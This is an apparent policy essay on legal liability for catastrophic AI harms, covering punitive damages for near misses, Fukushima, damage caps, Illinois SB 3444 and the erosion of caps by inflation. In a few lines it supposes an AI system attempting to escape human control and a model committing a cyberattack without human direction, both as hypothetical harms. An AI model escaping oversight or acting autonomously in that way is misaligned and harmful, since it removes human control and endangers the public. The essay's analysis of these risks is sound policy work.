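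The $2 billion award in this simplified example makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if deploying such a system was almost certain to lead to a case like this. If the chance was 1 in 10, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect.

In the worked example, the developer expects to pay only $6 million of the $100 million a year in expected harm from event C. Suppose every event A, the $2 billion loss, is a near miss for event C. On average, event A happens 200 times for each event C, so courts could make up the missing $94 million a year by adding $4.7 billion in punitive damages to each event A, an amount the developer could afford. A precaution that halved the probability of both events would then save the developer $70 million a year, which is exactly the expected harm prevented. It would save only $23 million without punitive damages.

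The scheme fails if near misses are rare. If only one event A in 20 were a near miss, there would be ten near misses for each catastrophe (event C), and the punitive award would have to be $94 billion, more than the developer owns. The developer could pay the necessary awards only if there were at least 17 near misses for each catastrophe.

Human extinction is even harder to deter. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. This developer could not pay an award of that size, even if a near miss were certain to come first. Weil's proposal can therefore restore much of the deterrence that insolvency removes for a trillion-dollar disaster, but only part of it for extinction.

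### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) thanks Weil for feedback and raises four objections to the proposal. Weil does not appear to have published a direct reply, but he has answered versions of most of these objections elsewhere.

Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process and would require a change across all of tort law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove against an AI developer. The awards could also far exceed the harm. In the clinical trial example, they are 200 times the compensatory damages, while the Supreme Court usually allows only single-digit multiples. In the worked example, the multiple is only 2.35 because event A is very costly.

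Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to make the change themselves. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a related case for reforming punitive damages decades ago, but courts did not follow it. A legislature could change the rule for AI alone, which would answer the complaint about disrupting the rest of tort law. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the due process problem by giving developers clear notice. Even so, nobody can be confident that the Supreme Court would accept a multiple of 200.

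Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks. Weil replies that developers need only expect such cases, which could include a failed attempt by an AI system to escape human control. If the threat of liability deters developers, the cases may never happen. But he admits that developers may still take too much risk if they are confident that near misses are unlikely. This is probably the most serious objection, because a dangerous system may cause no near misses before a catastrophe, and no change in the law can fix that.

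The third objection is that courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and erratic, and would leave out much of the available information. Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He adds that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

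But errors that cancel out on average can still weaken deterrence when a developer has limited assets. Suppose a developer can pay at most $60 billion, the correct total award is $40 billion, and the jury is equally likely to award nothing or $80 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $30 billion.

A fixed formula would reduce this variation. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that uses a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone and increases damages with the number of items that apply. Weil finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary, but he would accept a statutory formula if researchers could develop a good one.

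Finally, Trout argues that punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal about which precautions to take, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than precautions. Suppose a precaution halves the chance of event C but leaves near misses as common as before. The precaution saves the developer $50 million a year if juries recognize the improvement and halve their awards, but only $3 million if they don't notice it.

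The opposite mistake is also possible, because a developer could prevent half of the near misses without making event C any less likely. If awards stayed the same size, the developer would save $67 million a year by preventing $20 million of expected harm. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and said the formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. That is the right principle, but it requires juries to make the kind of estimate that Trout doubts they can make.

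Trout prefers mandatory government insurance, with fees based on regular surveys of experts. Estimating the risk would still be hard, but a developer would learn the fee before it trained a model rather than after a lawsuit. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February in which Weil would again propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

The ARCH Act would do little to implement the punitive damages proposal. It contains no new rule on punitive damages, and many near misses would fall below its thresholds, including the clinical trial with 100 people injured and $10 million of harm.

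### Unlimited liability after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Under a 1961 law, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was strictly liable for the damage, with no cap. The law exempts operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government took the view that the exemption did not apply.

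The law also required TEPCO to hold ¥120 billion of cover for the plant (about $800 million at the late 2022 exchange rate). Private nuclear insurance did not cover earthquakes or tsunamis, so operators bought that part of their cover from the state.

The compensation has reached almost 100 times the required amount. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) put the total at ¥11.55 trillion by 25 April 2025. About ¥7.4 trillion, including decontamination costs, went to companies and sole traders, and most of the rest went to individuals. TEPCO expected the total to exceed ¥11.7 trillion, or roughly $80 billion, by the end of August 2026.

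Almost all of this money came through a body the state created in 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government issues bonds to the corporation, which cashes them to make grants to TEPCO as compensation falls due. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports about ¥11.55 trillion in grants by 23 July 2026, compared with ¥188.9 billion from the company's indemnity contracts with the state. By then, TEPCO had applied for funding 171 times.

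TEPCO does not record the grants as ordinary debt, which has helped keep it solvent. The corporation repays the government over time, partly from yearly contributions by Japan's nuclear operators and an extra contribution by TEPCO. Electricity customers therefore bear part of the cost through their bills. The Japan Times (2018) described the money as in effect an interest-free loan, so taxpayers bear the cost of waiting for repayment. In 2022, Japan's Board of Audit found that repayment was behind schedule and might take more than 40 years, AP (2022) reported.

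Japan's government has financed the compensation even though the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable for the Fukushima accident. In August 2026, more than 15 years after the accident, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the government, according to Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* (2026).

Fukushima provides little evidence on whether unlimited liability makes a company more careful. Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident, but one accident can't show how TEPCO would have behaved under a cap. The threat of personal liability for managers also turned out to be weaker than it first appeared. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

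The evidence on compensation is clearer. Because TEPCO's liability had no limit, victims kept their legal claims even as the total rose far above the required cover. But they depended on the government to provide the cash. The government could expect to recover much of it from companies that would be selling electricity for decades. A government might have much less hope of recovering money from an AI developer whose customers and staff left after a catastrophe.

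## Fixed dollar caps and how they differ from immunity

A legislature that finds unlimited liability too harsh can cap it at a fixed dollar amount. It must then decide whether the cap applies to the whole disaster, to each victim, or to only one kind of loss, a choice that matters more to victims in larger disasters.

### Kinds of limit

A per-event cap, like those in the earlier examples, limits the total compensation for everyone harmed in one disaster. American law has one for passenger rail. In 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The cap limited the passengers' total compensation to $200 million, and the judge who divided the money concluded that their claims were worth far more.

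A cap per claimant limits what each victim can recover, so the company's total liability still grows with the number of victims. Virginia's medical malpractice law works this way. Most other American malpractice caps limit only noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, disfigurement or the loss of a relative's companionship. They don't limit damages for medical bills and lost wages.

An insurance limit differs from a damage cap because it is a term in a contract between a company and its insurer. Once the insurer has paid up to the limit, the company owes the rest. A law that requires $300 million of insurance therefore doesn't cap liability at $300 million.

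Suppose the developer in the worked example, with its $60 billion of reachable assets, is liable for a disaster that kills 200 people. Courts value each death at $5 million, with $4 million for economic losses and $1 million for noneconomic damages. The table compares what each family would receive in this disaster and in one that kills 20,000 people.

| Rule | Each family receives, 200 deaths | Each family receives, 20,000 deaths |
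|---|---|---|
| No limit | $5 million | $3 million |
| $500 million cap per event | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| $2 million cap per claimant | $2 million | $2 million |
| $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages | $4.25 million | $3 million |
| $300 million insurance limit, no cap | $5 million | $3 million |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |

The larger disaster costs $100 billion, so the developer runs out of money under three of these rules. The cap on noneconomic damages makes no difference in that case, because the developer can't pay even the economic losses. In the smaller disaster, the cap reduces each family's compensation by $750,000. Real caps of this kind reduce compensation by the largest share for the families of children and retired people, who lose little income.

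Only a cap per event lets insurers and investors know in advance the most that one disaster could cost. It limits the total by reducing each victim's payment as the number of victims rises. The total also depends on what counts as one event. If a faulty model corrupts records at 400 hospitals over a month, a $500 million cap could mean $500 million in total or $500 million for each hospital.

### The European Parliament's proposal

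The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a true cap on damages for AI harms. In this resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and attached a draft. Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable for harm the system caused, even if the system acted autonomously. The operator's main defense would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control.

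"Operator" included the party using the system and, in some cases, a company that continuously shaped the technology and supplied essential support. A frontier developer running its model for customers might be the second kind of operator. But product liability law would generally apply instead of the new rules where it already covered such a company.

The operator would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. These caps would apply per event, although the draft's reference to the death of "an affected person" makes them look like caps per claimant. Under the next paragraph, if the same operation of the same system harmed several people, their payments would be reduced in proportion until the total fitted under the maximum. A hundred deaths would therefore bring €20,000 each.

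The Parliament's draft says that its ceiling should be much lower than the one in product liability law because it concerns harm to a single person from a single operation. That reasoning supports a low cap per claimant, but it doesn't justify making a hundred families share the amount meant for one.

If each disaster in the worked example counted as one operation, the developer would owe at most €3 million for each. Its expected liability would be about €63,000 a year, compared with $86 million without a cap. If event B counted as 4,000 separate operations, the maximum for that event would rise to €12 billion. The draft does not define "operation", so courts would have had to choose between these results.

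The draft set no European cap on damages for systems outside the high-risk list. Their operators would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault, and national law would determine the amount of compensation. Someone injured by a lower-risk system could therefore recover more than someone injured by a high-risk one.

The Parliament's bargain was reasonable for an accident with one victim. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would not have to prove fault, and the operator would have to carry enough insurance to pay up to the ceiling. For mass disasters, the draft encouraged but did not require member states to set up temporary compensation funds. The resolution also rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance. Apart from product liability claims, victims would have depended on what their own governments chose to do.

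The Commission did not adopt this approach in its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Illinois SB 3444

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have given developers immunity. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. A developer would owe nothing for a "critical harm" if it had published two documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not remove its protection.

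Under the bill, a critical harm had to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer could therefore be immune if its model carried out a cyberattack of that scale alone, but face full liability if a person directed the same attack. This distinction is strange because a model acting outside anyone's control is one of the dangers its developer is best placed to prevent.

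The first document was a safety and security protocol that summarized how the developer tested for dangers, what results would cause concern, how it reduced risks and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model. The second was a transparency report, published at release, that summarized the test results and the developer's response to any risks found. Developers could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require a model to pass them.

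A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated similarly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting certain European Union safety requirements, or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing. The agency would not have to find the models safe. The whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

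If all three events in the worked example met the definition, a developer that qualified for immunity would see its expected liability fall from $86 million a year to zero. Under a $1 billion cap, it would still be $21.1 million a year. With immunity, the $10 million testing program that halves the probability of event B would save the developer nothing in liability, unless a court considered it reckless to go without the program.

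Immunity does not have to weaken precaution this much. As under negligence, a developer that can avoid its entire liability by meeting a condition has a strong reason to meet it. The developer in the worked example would pay up to $86 million a year to qualify, so a legislature could demand expensive precautions and independent proof that they work. SB 3444 offered the same immunity for publishing documents and avoiding recklessness. Even a well-designed immunity would leave victims with no claim against the developer.

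OpenAI backed the bill in April and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also wanted to avoid conflicting state rules, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It told CBS News, in *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, that it hoped to work with Cunningham on a version that paired transparency with "real accountability."

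Legal scholars were also critical. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. The critics are right that the bill required little of developers, but "all liability" in Anthropic's statement is an overstatement, because developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct.

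Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, mentioned no conditions, so the result shows little about what voters would think of immunity in return for strict safety requirements.

OpenAI changed its position in May. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor," according to a Transformer report reposted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards and had said nothing about the liability provision. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's general endorsement of the bill's approach in April, since the shield was its central provision.

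By then Cunningham himself had said that the final bill was very unlikely to contain sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land. The Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists no floor vote. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, where it has stayed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261 and required outside audits. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill with that requirement, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The state attorney general and the emergency management agency will enforce it. The law firm McDermott explains in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

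Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that the bill would not protect self-driving vehicles or developers who acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct.

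The RISE Act would leave a patient injured by bad AI advice with a claim against the doctor, who normally carries insurance. That makes the act easier to justify than SB 3444, under which the remaining defendant might be a terrorist with no money. But the RISE Act would work badly in a catastrophe. If a dam collapsed because an engineering firm relied on a faulty model, the firm's insurance might cover only a small part of the loss.

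### Trout's case for a high cap

Trout's proposal is more generous to victims than either immunity or the European Parliament's cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, requiring them to carry insurance, and setting the cap well above what they could otherwise pay. Trout argues for a cap because insurers need a limit on their losses, insolvency already limits liability, and a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity more than it increased their care.

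The first claim is correct about insurers but doesn't show that damages need to be capped, because an insurer can limit its losses by writing a limit into the policy. Most American drivers have insurance limits far below what they could owe after a serious crash, and the law does not cap their liability at those limits. Policy limits don't fully protect insurers, since American courts can make an insurer pay more if it unreasonably refuses to settle a claim. Still, Japan combined compulsory cover with unlimited liability for TEPCO, so the two can coexist.

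Trout's stronger argument is that uncapped liability could make insurance prohibitively expensive if the law required developers to insure their entire liability. Insurers have to commit capital to pay very large claims, even when the claims are unlikely. If they charged 1 percent of the policy limit each year for this, a $1 trillion policy would cost $10 billion a year, a hundred times the expected loss from event C. But even $200 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year, which suggests that Trout's own cap might be too high for compulsory insurance to cover in full. A legislature could require a smaller amount of insurance and still leave the developer liable for the rest.

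The second claim depends on the developer's size. It holds for the developer in the worked example, but a $200 billion cap could matter a great deal to Alphabet, whose market value passed $3 trillion in 2025. A court might be able to collect more than $200 billion from a company that large, in which case victims would lose money they could have recovered without the cap. Developers differ too much in size for one fixed amount to stay well above what each of them could pay. Inflation would also erode the cap's value.

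If the smaller developer had to carry insurance up to the cap, and its assets and insurance together came to $200 billion, victims of event C would receive $200 billion instead of $60 billion. Halving the probability of that event would then reduce expected payments by $10 million a year, compared with $3 million when the developer has only its own money. The developer would receive much of that saving through a lower premium, but only if insurers noticed the precaution. These gains come from the insurance requirement and would exist without a cap if the developer could buy the same cover.

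The main difficulty is the supply of insurance. Trout later estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of it, which implies that private insurers would provide only a small part of the required amount. The rest would have to come from other developers or the government.

The third claim, about care and activity, is the hardest to test. Suppose the law raised the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion and somehow ensured that the money was available. Halving the probability of event C would then be worth $50 million a year to the developer instead of $10 million, so the developer would have reason to buy any precaution that achieved this at a cost between those two amounts. Trout's claim therefore implies that few of these precautions exist, or that developers would ignore them.

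The prediction could be right, but it's easy to think of further precautions that might be useful. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service costs much more than protecting it from ordinary criminals, and a developer could keep spending on that for a long time before running out of useful measures. For frontier AI, reducing activity can also be a form of care. A company that delays a dangerous model until it understands the model better may have taken the most effective precaution available. The $200 billion figure is best treated as a guess about where extra liability stops being useful.

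Trout's strongest practical argument may be that a cap gives developers something in return for strict liability and compulsory insurance. A legislature might reasonably accept that trade if it could not pass those measures without a cap.

### Evidence from medical malpractice

The best-known evidence on whether damage caps make potential defendants less careful comes from American medicine, because states adopted caps at different times. Researchers can compare changes in patient outcomes in states that adopted a cap with changes over the same years in states that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide trends but can't rule out the effects of other changes that occurred only in the states with new caps.

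*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, examines five states that adopted caps on noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas). Zabinski and Black used hospital discharge records to count largely preventable events such as infections, blood clots after surgery and instruments left inside patients. These events rose by roughly 15 percent on average in the states with new caps, relative to the comparison states. The increase was gradual, with little change in the first two years.

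Harms that rarely lead to lawsuits also increased. Zabinski and Black interpret this as a general relaxation of care. A hospital facing smaller judgments might, for example, spend less on training or staffing, which would affect many kinds of error. This is plausible, but five states are a small sample, and hospital records were designed for billing rather than measuring safety.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found that health care quality did not get measurably worse after states capped noneconomic damages. The estimated effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They used a national sample of hospital discharges from the late 1970s to 2005, with measures of quality that included deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions and injuries to mothers during childbirth.

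The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Frakes and Jena mostly examined earlier caps and used different measures of harm. Their data also ended just as the caps Zabinski and Black studied were taking effect, so they could not have detected the later increase.

Frakes and Jena also studied changes in the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that courts expect from doctors. They found signs that the quality of care improved when the law began to require higher standards. The standard the law sets may therefore matter as much as the size of the damages for failing to meet it. This is relevant to a bill like SB 3444, which would have required little.

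Both studies are weak evidence about AI catastrophes. Hospitals injure patients often enough for managers to see patterns in their own records, but disasters are too rare for AI developers to do the same. The malpractice caps also limited only awards for pain, to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and left economic damages uncapped. A cap per event could remove billions of dollars of a developer's liability at once.

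Insurance also makes it harder to compare doctors with AI developers. Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, so they rarely pay large judgments themselves. An AI developer with little insurance might react much more strongly to a cap, while one that considers a catastrophe practically impossible might not react at all. We can't tell from the medical results which effect would be larger.

Similar studies of AI disasters will not settle the question soon either. Suppose 20 developers like the one in the worked example operated for ten years. They would cause event B 0.2 times on average, or 0.4 times if a cap made them careless enough to double its probability. A decade without such a disaster would be likely in both cases. Researchers could learn more by comparing developers' behavior before and after a change in liability, such as how much they spend on testing or how often they delay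 a release.

### Caps in court

The US Supreme Court upheld a cap on liability for catastrophic harm in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that also arranged layers of compensation, capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap. A federal district court had ruled it unconstitutional because the amount had no rational relation to the possible losses, the cap encouraged irresponsibility, and victims received nothing adequate in return.

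The Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent. It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which is constitutional under the due process clause unless Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. It found the cap a rational way to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants, as Congress wanted. The Court accepted the $560 million figure partly because experts considered a larger accident extremely unlikely, and partly because Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened.

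The Court was not persuaded that the cap would make operators careless, because federal regulators had to review a plant's safety before licensing it and an accident could still bankrupt the plant's owner. The Court also held that victims received a fair substitute for their ordinary claims, because they would have access to an assured fund and, in a major accident, would not have to prove fault. It left open whether the Constitution requires any substitute.

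The residents had the right to sue only if the cap affected them. The courts found that it did, because Duke Power probably would not have completed the plants without it. The cap had therefore increased the activity the residents feared, as Shavell's model would predict.

A federal cap on AI liability would probably receive the same deference. But the Court's reasons for upholding the nuclear cap apply less well to AI, because frontier developers do not need a federal safety license and no assured fund exists for victims. Weil told Politico, according to PPC Land, that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters but no similar consensus exists for AI. Federal immunity with no fund and no serious regulation would therefore raise a question that the Court left open in *Duke Power*.

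State caps face additional obstacles because state constitutions can protect injured people more strongly than the federal one does. Georgia's Supreme Court struck down the state's malpractice cap in 2010, reasoning that the right to a jury trial includes having the jury decide what an injury is worth, so the legislature can't automatically reduce the award. Florida's Supreme Court rejected caps in 2014 and 2017 on equal protection grounds. It objected in part that a cap on the total award gives each person less when several people share the same loss. A per-event cap for an AI disaster would have that effect on a much larger scale.

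The supreme courts of California and Ohio, by contrast, have upheld caps on noneconomic damages, and Texas voters amended their constitution in 2003 to allow them.

SB 3444 would have been especially vulnerable to a constitutional challenge in Illinois. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court struck down a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages in injury cases, relying partly on a clause in the state constitution that forbids laws arbitrarily favoring one group. In 2010 it also struck down the state's malpractice caps, holding that the legislature had taken over judges' power to reduce excessive awards. SB 3444 would have removed claims instead of reducing awards, so the 2010 ruling might not have applied. But victims could still have argued that the bill arbitrarily favored AI developers, because a developer would owe nothing for killing 100 people when a chemical company would have to pay. A federal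 cap would avoid these state-law challenges, because a valid federal statute overrides state constitutions.

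## Inflation and the political history of cap amounts

A cap fixed in dollars loses real value every year that prices rise. If prices rise at a yearly rate g, a cap of C dollars is worth C / (1 + g)^t in today's money after t years. At 3 percent inflation, a $15 billion cap would be worth about $8.3 billion after 20 years. To keep its original value, it would have to rise to $27.1 billion.

In event B, the $40 billion loss, a $15 billion cap leaves victims with 37.5 cents for each dollar lost. Twenty years later the same destruction would cost $72.2 billion, and the cap would leave them with 21 cents. Inflation would also reduce the developer's incentive to take precautions, without any vote to weaken the law. Under the cap, halving the probability of event B saves the developer $7.5 million a year, so it would pay $5 million for a precaution that did this. By the fourteenth year the saving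 would be worth less than $5 million in today's money, and the developer would stop paying.

Consumer price inflation can understate how much value a fixed cap loses. Much of a badly injured person's loss is the cost of future care, and if medical costs rose 5 percent a year, $15 billion would buy as much care in 20 years as $5.7 billion buys now. A company's assets can also grow while the cap stays fixed. If the developer's $60 billion of reachable assets grew 10 percent a year, they would reach about $404 billion in 20 years, and the cap would fall from 25 percent of those assets to less than 4 percent.

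### Two limits of $250,000

In 1975 California capped noneconomic damages in malpractice cases at $250,000. The cap was still $250,000 in 2022, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed a bill to change it. The federal consumer price index averaged 53.8 in 1975 and 292.7 in 2022, so the cap would have had to rise to about $1.36 million to keep its value. By 2022, $250,000 was worth about $46,000 in 1975 money, so the cap affected many more patients, including those whose injuries would once have led to awards well below it.

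Doctors and their insurers gained from the delay because inflation reduced the real value of their maximum liability for pain and suffering each year, without anyone having to propose a cut. Patients and their lawyers needed a new law just to preserve that value. In 2014 they put Proposition 46 on the ballot, which would have raised the cap to about $1.1 million and indexed it to inflation, but voters rejected it by two to one.

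The cap rose only when its defenders faced another ballot campaign. In 2022 the two sides agreed on a compromise, AB 35, which the Office of the Governor of California credited to "decades of negotiations" in *Governor Newsom Signs Legislation to Modernize California's Medical Malpractice System* (2022). According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the limit for injuries started at $350,000 in January 2023 and rises by $40,000 a year for ten years, while the limit for deaths started at $500,000 and rises by $50,000 a year. After that, both rise 2 percent a year. The injury limit is now $470,000, according to TDIA's *How MICRA affects California malpractice claims*.

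The scheduled steps end at $750,000 and $1 million in 2033. Both are below the $1.36 million needed to match the original cap's value in 2022, even before another decade of inflation. Doctors therefore kept much of the benefit they had gained from inflation. The California Medical Association's *MICRA Modernization 2022* could reasonably present the deal as a way to keep malpractice insurance predictable and affordable.

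Congress has not adjusted the payments in the federal vaccine injury program for inflation, even partially. It created the program in 1986 to compensate families from a trust fund instead of through ordinary lawsuits. The program pays $250,000 for a death, and in August 2026 the U.S. Code still limited compensation for pain and suffering to the same amount. The death benefit would have needed to reach about $668,000 by 2022 to keep its value. Because the benefit is a flat payment, inflation reduces its value for every bereaved family, whereas a cap on damages affects only the larger awards.

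The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program's advisory commission called for inflation adjustments in 2001, according to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Cap Needs Inflation Adjustments, ACCV Says* (2001). A year later, the federal health department resisted a House proposal to raise the death benefit because it feared the cost, according to Pink Sheet's *VICP Compensation Increase For Death Could Overwhelm Budget, HHS Says* (2002). Compensation comes from a vaccine tax, which Congress set in 1997 at 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. The tax isn't indexed to inflation either, so it would not have risen along with an indexed benefit.

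Congress has had chances to raise the death benefit. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* describes several changes to the program since 1988, including one that let it cover new vaccines sooner. But the families who would gain most from a higher benefit are those whose relatives have not yet died, and they have no reason to lobby for it.

### The offshore limit

As passed, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the company responsible for an offshore oil facility liable for all cleanup costs plus up to $75 million in other damages, such as lost income and harm to wildlife. It also required the president to raise that limit at least every three years to reflect significant increases in consumer prices.

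No president or agency raised the offshore limit for 24 years. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the limit was still $75 million. By then it should have been about $125 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. "Twenty years of inflation have been ignored," one speaker complained at a U.S. Senate hearing.

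Divided responsibility probably contributed to the delay. A presidential order had split the duty among several agencies. The Coast Guard first adjusted the limits for ships and deepwater ports in 2009, and the Interior Department first adjusted its offshore limit in December 2014. In *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2014), the department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management calculated that prices had risen 78.2 percent between 1990 and 2013 and raised the limit to $133.65 million. None of the 16 public comments opposed the increase, and the oil company ConocoPhillips supported it.

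The limit rose to $137.7 million in 2018 and $167.8 million in 2023. The second increase covered six years of inflation, despite the agency's duty to adjust the limit every three years. The agency wrote in *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* (2023) that it had no discretion over the adjustment. In late July 2026, more than three years after that increase, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Published Rules* listed no further adjustment. Prices had risen about 7 percent between 2022 and 2024 alone, above the 3 percent that the agency treats as significant.

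A late adjustment benefits any company that has a large spill in the meantime. If a spill in 2010 had caused $500 million in damages and the limit had applied, the responsible company would have saved about $50 million because nobody had updated the figure. A federal trust fund, financed largely by a tax on every barrel of oil, covers damages above the limit and would have paid the difference. But the fund could pay at most $1 billion per spill, so in a much larger disaster the victims would have borne the difference.

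Timely inflation adjustments would still have left the limit far too low for the Gulf spill. BP estimated its total costs at about $41 billion, although this included cleanup and penalties, which the limit does not cover. An inflation adjustment preserves the real value of the original amount, even if that amount was a mistake. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management called the limit "already potentially too low" in 2014, but it had authority to adjust it only for inflation.

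### Why Congress did not raise the limit in 2010

Only Congress could make a larger change. In May 2010, Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have raised the limit to $10 billion and applied it to the Gulf spill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) reports that the bill would also have removed the $1 billion limit on payments from the trust fund for one spill. Menendez asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, blocked it, and James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, blocked a second attempt the following week.

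In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Murkowski objected that $10 billion in strict liability would prevent all but the largest oil companies from getting financing, bonds or insurance. According to the newspaper article *Republican senator blocks higher liability cap on oil spills* (2010), Inhofe argued that the largest companies would welcome a high limit because it would shut out smaller rivals. Menendez replied that some of these "independent" companies were worth $40 billion, and that a smaller company drilling in deep water should still be responsible for the damage it caused.

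The worry about small companies was reasonable, but Murkowski overstated it. According to testimony to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, the bill replaced the $75 million figure with $10 billion. That change alone would not have required anyone to buy $10 billion of insurance, because a separate provision set how much companies had to show they could pay, up to a maximum of $150 million. Lenders might still have avoided a company that a single spill could bankrupt.

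Supporters of a higher limit also disagreed about what should replace the existing one. In June the Senate's environment committee voted to remove the limit, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate panel removes spill liability cap, passes Menendez bill*. Inhofe preferred to let the president set limits according to a well's risk factors, such as water depth and pressure. Another proposal covered only the Gulf spill, and Vote Smart's *Unanimous-Consent Request--S. 3462* records the objection that it would be a bill of attainder, a law that unconstitutionally punishes a particular party without a trial.

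The House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling, but the Senate never voted on its own versions. BP had promised to pay all legitimate claims without relying on the $75 million limit, and it paid far more. This probably reduced the pressure on Congress, since the victims in the news did not need a new law to collect.

Congress could act quickly on the spill when nobody stood to lose much. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* lists a bill that let the government draw more money from the trust fund for the response. A senator introduced it on 9 June 2010, and President Obama signed it six days later. A higher liability limit would have cost companies money, and they could fight it. Its opponents only had to prevent a vote.

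### Regular adjustment for nuclear operators

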